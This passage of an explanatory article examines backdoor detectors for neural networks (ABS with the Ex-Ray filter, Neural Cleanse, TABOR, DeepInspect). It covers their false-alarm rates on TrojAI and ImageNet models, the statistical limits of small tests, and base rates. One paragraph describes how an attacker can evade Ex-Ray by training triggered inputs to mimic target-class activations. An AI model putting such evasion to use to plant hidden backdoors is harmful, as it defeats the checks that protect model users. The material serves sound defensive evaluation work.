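4. The program compares the masks. It treats the trigger as natural if the sum of min(M₁, M₂) is more than 0.8 times the sum of the smaller mask.

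Suppose that M₁ is (1, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.4), whose entries add up to 2. A trigger with M₂ = (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0.1, 0) relies on nearly the same features. The overlap is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, above the limit of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the program dismisses the trigger as natural. A planted trigger might have M₂ = (0, 1, 0.2, 0.8, 0). Its overlap is 0.2, far below the limit of 1.6, so the program reports a backdoor. The program declares a model clean only if it dismisses every recovered trigger.

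The two masks for a natural trigger can differ by chance, because each search may reach a different solution. The program therefore also tries each mask in place of the other. If the swapped masks change the answers as intended more than 80% of the time, it still treats the trigger as natural.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can hide the source class's features instead of adding the target's, and copying features only from the target class to the source would miss such triggers. On patches from TrojAI's second round, a version that copied only in that direction raised the same number of false alarms as the full method but found 157 backdoored models instead of 198.

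### What the filter gains and loses

The table shows the results for ABS alone and with Ex-Ray on TrojAI's training models and on some ImageNet classifiers.

| Models and triggers | Backdoors found, ABS | With Ex-Ray | False alarms, ABS | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patches | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, photo filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, patches | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
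| Round 3, photo filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, patches | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, photo filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

On the TrojAI models, Ex-Ray cut the false-alarm rate from 39–75% to 3–11%. It also dismissed many planted triggers, so the detection rate fell from 85–96% to 59–79%. The improvement held on NIST's hidden models, where the AUC rose to about 0.9 in all three rounds.

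The starting figures are worse than ABS would produce with cautious settings, because Liu, Shen and colleagues chose large caps so that ABS would miss few backdoors and Ex-Ray would have many natural triggers to remove. But each row covers only one kind of trigger. A user who doesn't know which kind to expect would run both searches, which in the second round could produce up to 51 false alarms on 552 clean models, or 9%.

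Ex-Ray also reduced Neural Cleanse's false alarms on second-round patches from 332 to 73, but the number of backdoored models found fell from 180 to 127.

Ex-Ray's mistakes come from comparing a trigger with the features that distinguish the source and target signs. In one clean model, the two signs were so alike that a small, arbitrary change could make the model mistake one for the other. That change resembled neither sign's distinctive features, so Ex-Ray took it for a planted trigger. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon and the two signs differed mainly in their red and white borders, so Ex-Ray dismissed the trigger as natural.

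An attacker can exploit this weakness by training a network so that triggered pictures produce activations like those of the target class. The strongest attack that left the network usable lowered its accuracy from 89% to 82%. ABS with Ex-Ray still caught the backdoored model, but it also flagged 65% of the clean models, compared with none under the weakest attack. The attack doesn't alter the clean models, so the researchers presumably changed a cut-off to keep catching the backdoored one.

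### What a test without errors can prove

If a detector wrongly flags a share p of clean models, the chance that it passes all n clean models in a test is (1 − p)^n. For five models and a false-alarm rate of 45%, that is 0.55^5, or about 5%. A test in which all five clean models pass therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence. The table applies the same calculation to tests in which every clean model passed.

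| Test | Clean models | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR, preprint | 2 | 78% |
| TABOR, ICDM version | 5 | 45% |
| DeepInspect | 5 at most | 45% |
| Microsoft's language-model scanner | 13 | 21% |
| BAN | 60 | 5% |
| ABS, with a cut-off of 88% | 144 | 2% |

Chen and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0% for DeepInspect. If that comes from five clean models, one per benchmark, the true rate could still be as high as 45% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). Two of the benchmarks use the same face-recognition data, so there may have been only four different clean models, which would raise the limit to 53%.

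TABOR's backdoored models provide more evidence about false alarms than its five clean ones, because each backdoored model contains labels that nobody attacked. TABOR flagged at least one such label in 11 of 100 backdoored models. If those labels behave as they would in a clean model, TABOR's false-alarm rate is probably nearer 11% than zero.

The ABS row calls for more caution than its large sample suggests. Liu and colleagues published scores without classifying the models as backdoored or clean, and the 88% cut-off comes from their released code. If they chose it after seeing these scores, the same scores can't show how well it works on new models.

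The 144 models are also much less varied than their number implies. Of these, 140 belong to seven groups of 20, and the models in each group share a design and were each trained on a random 90% of the same pictures. Natural triggers come largely from regularities in those pictures, so testing a group of 20 is a little like testing one model 20 times. A limit of 2% would apply only to models of the same kind. On TrojAI's clean models, with different pictures and a larger cap, ABS's false-alarm rate was at least 39%.

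Outside tests of TABOR also produced different false-alarm rates. TABOR flagged about 7 of 40 clean models in the FeatureRE comparison, 3 of 130 in the tests for *Universal Soldier* and none of 60 in the BAN comparison. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two rates, 17.5% and 2.3%, so the data and settings must matter.

A low false-alarm rate also means little unless the detector still finds backdoors. Liu, Shen and colleagues ran TABOR and DeepInspect on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and two sets of 20 backdoored ones, one with reflections as triggers and one with composite triggers, which combine ordinary objects such as a car and an airplane. For each detector, they looked for the cut-off that best separated clean from backdoored models. TABOR then flagged no clean models but found only three of the 20 models with composite triggers and two of the 20 with reflections. DeepInspect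 found all 40 backdoored models but also flagged 19 of the 20 clean models in one comparison and all 20 in the other.

### A separate chance of error for every label

The cut-off of 2 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. Chen and colleagues say it gives a significance level of 0.05, which is roughly the share of values more than two standard deviations from the mean in either direction. But DeepInspect looks only for unusually small triggers, and 2.3% of normal values lie that far below the mean.

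Both figures apply to a single label, but the detector tests every label in the model. If the labels are independent, a clean model with N labels passes only when all N of them do, so the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.023)^N

The table shows the result for the models Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on. It also gives the cut-off that would keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole model, and the deviation factors they measured in backdoored models.

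| Labels | Chance of a false alarm at a cut-off of 2 | Cut-off for a 5% chance | DeepInspect's deviation factor, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 | 3.59 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 | 3.15 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| 2,622 | nearly 100% | 4.11 | 6.91 and 6.68 |

With the stricter cut-offs, DeepInspect would narrowly miss the backdoor in the 1,000-label model and only just detect the one in the traffic-sign model.

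Real models don't follow this calculation closely. In its designers' tests, Neural Cleanse passed a clean face recogniser with 1,283 labels, although the calculation predicts about 29 flagged labels. It flagged none of the 65 clean CIFAR-10 models in the *Universal Soldier* tests, where the calculation predicts 13. Its false-alarm rate on SecurityNet's CIFAR-10 models was 20.9%, almost exactly the predicted 21%, but its rate on the house-number models, which also have ten labels, was only 13.7%.

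Mask sizes may not follow a bell curve, partly because no mask can be smaller than zero pixels. This limits the anomaly index of a small mask to at most the median size divided by the scaled MAD. If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, this maximum is below 2, so the test can't flag any label. The detector will then never raise a false alarm on that model, but it will also miss any backdoor in it.

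The results for different labels aren't independent, because all the searches run on the same network and often on the same pictures. With only ten labels, the median absolute deviation can also be too small by chance, which makes ordinary masks look unusual. A natural trigger can also make one label's mask exceptionally small.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the search settings. In the ABS tests, with one clean picture per label, Neural Cleanse on its default settings passed 85%, 100% and 85% of the clean models for three CIFAR-10 network designs. When Liu and colleagues added altered copies of the pictures, these figures fell to 40%, 75% and 50%. The cut-off and the number of labels were the same in both runs, so a formula based only on those two numbers could not have predicted the change.

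A user therefore has to calibrate the cut-off on clean models trained for a similar task with a similar network design. The user runs the detector on each model with fixed settings and records the model's highest anomaly index. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cut-off should lie above about 95% of these values. The user should then check the cut-off on a separate set of clean models. Even if the detector raises no false alarms on that set, the set needs 59 models to rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%.

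This is practical for a company that screens many similar models, but someone who has downloaded a single network would have to train dozens of others to check it.

### When most models are clean

Even an accurate false-alarm rate doesn't tell a user how likely it is that a flagged model has a backdoor. That also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has one, and that a detector finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models:

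| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 clean models | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. A pass is more informative, because about 1 in 940 of the models that pass has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan.

This problem doesn't show up in tests such as TrojAI's, because about half their models have backdoors. With the same detector and an even split, 95% of the alarms would be correct.

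When backdoors are rare, most alarms would be false even with Ex-Ray. At the rates measured on second-round patches, only about 2% of ABS's alarms would be correct if 1 model in 100 were backdoored. Ex-Ray would raise that share to 17%. This large improvement would probably justify the missed backdoors if a person had to investigate every alarm.

Nobody knows how many of the models people download have backdoors. If 1 in 100 did, a detector that finds 90% of backdoors would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half its alarms to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing about 330 clean models without a false alarm, far more than any of the three 2019 detectors had in its original tests.

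Running a second detector on the flagged models could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 77% of the models that both flagged would have backdoors. But a natural trigger can make both detectors flag the same clean model, as happened when ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the one with the two blue octagons. Agreement between two trigger searches is therefore weaker evidence than the 77% figure implies.
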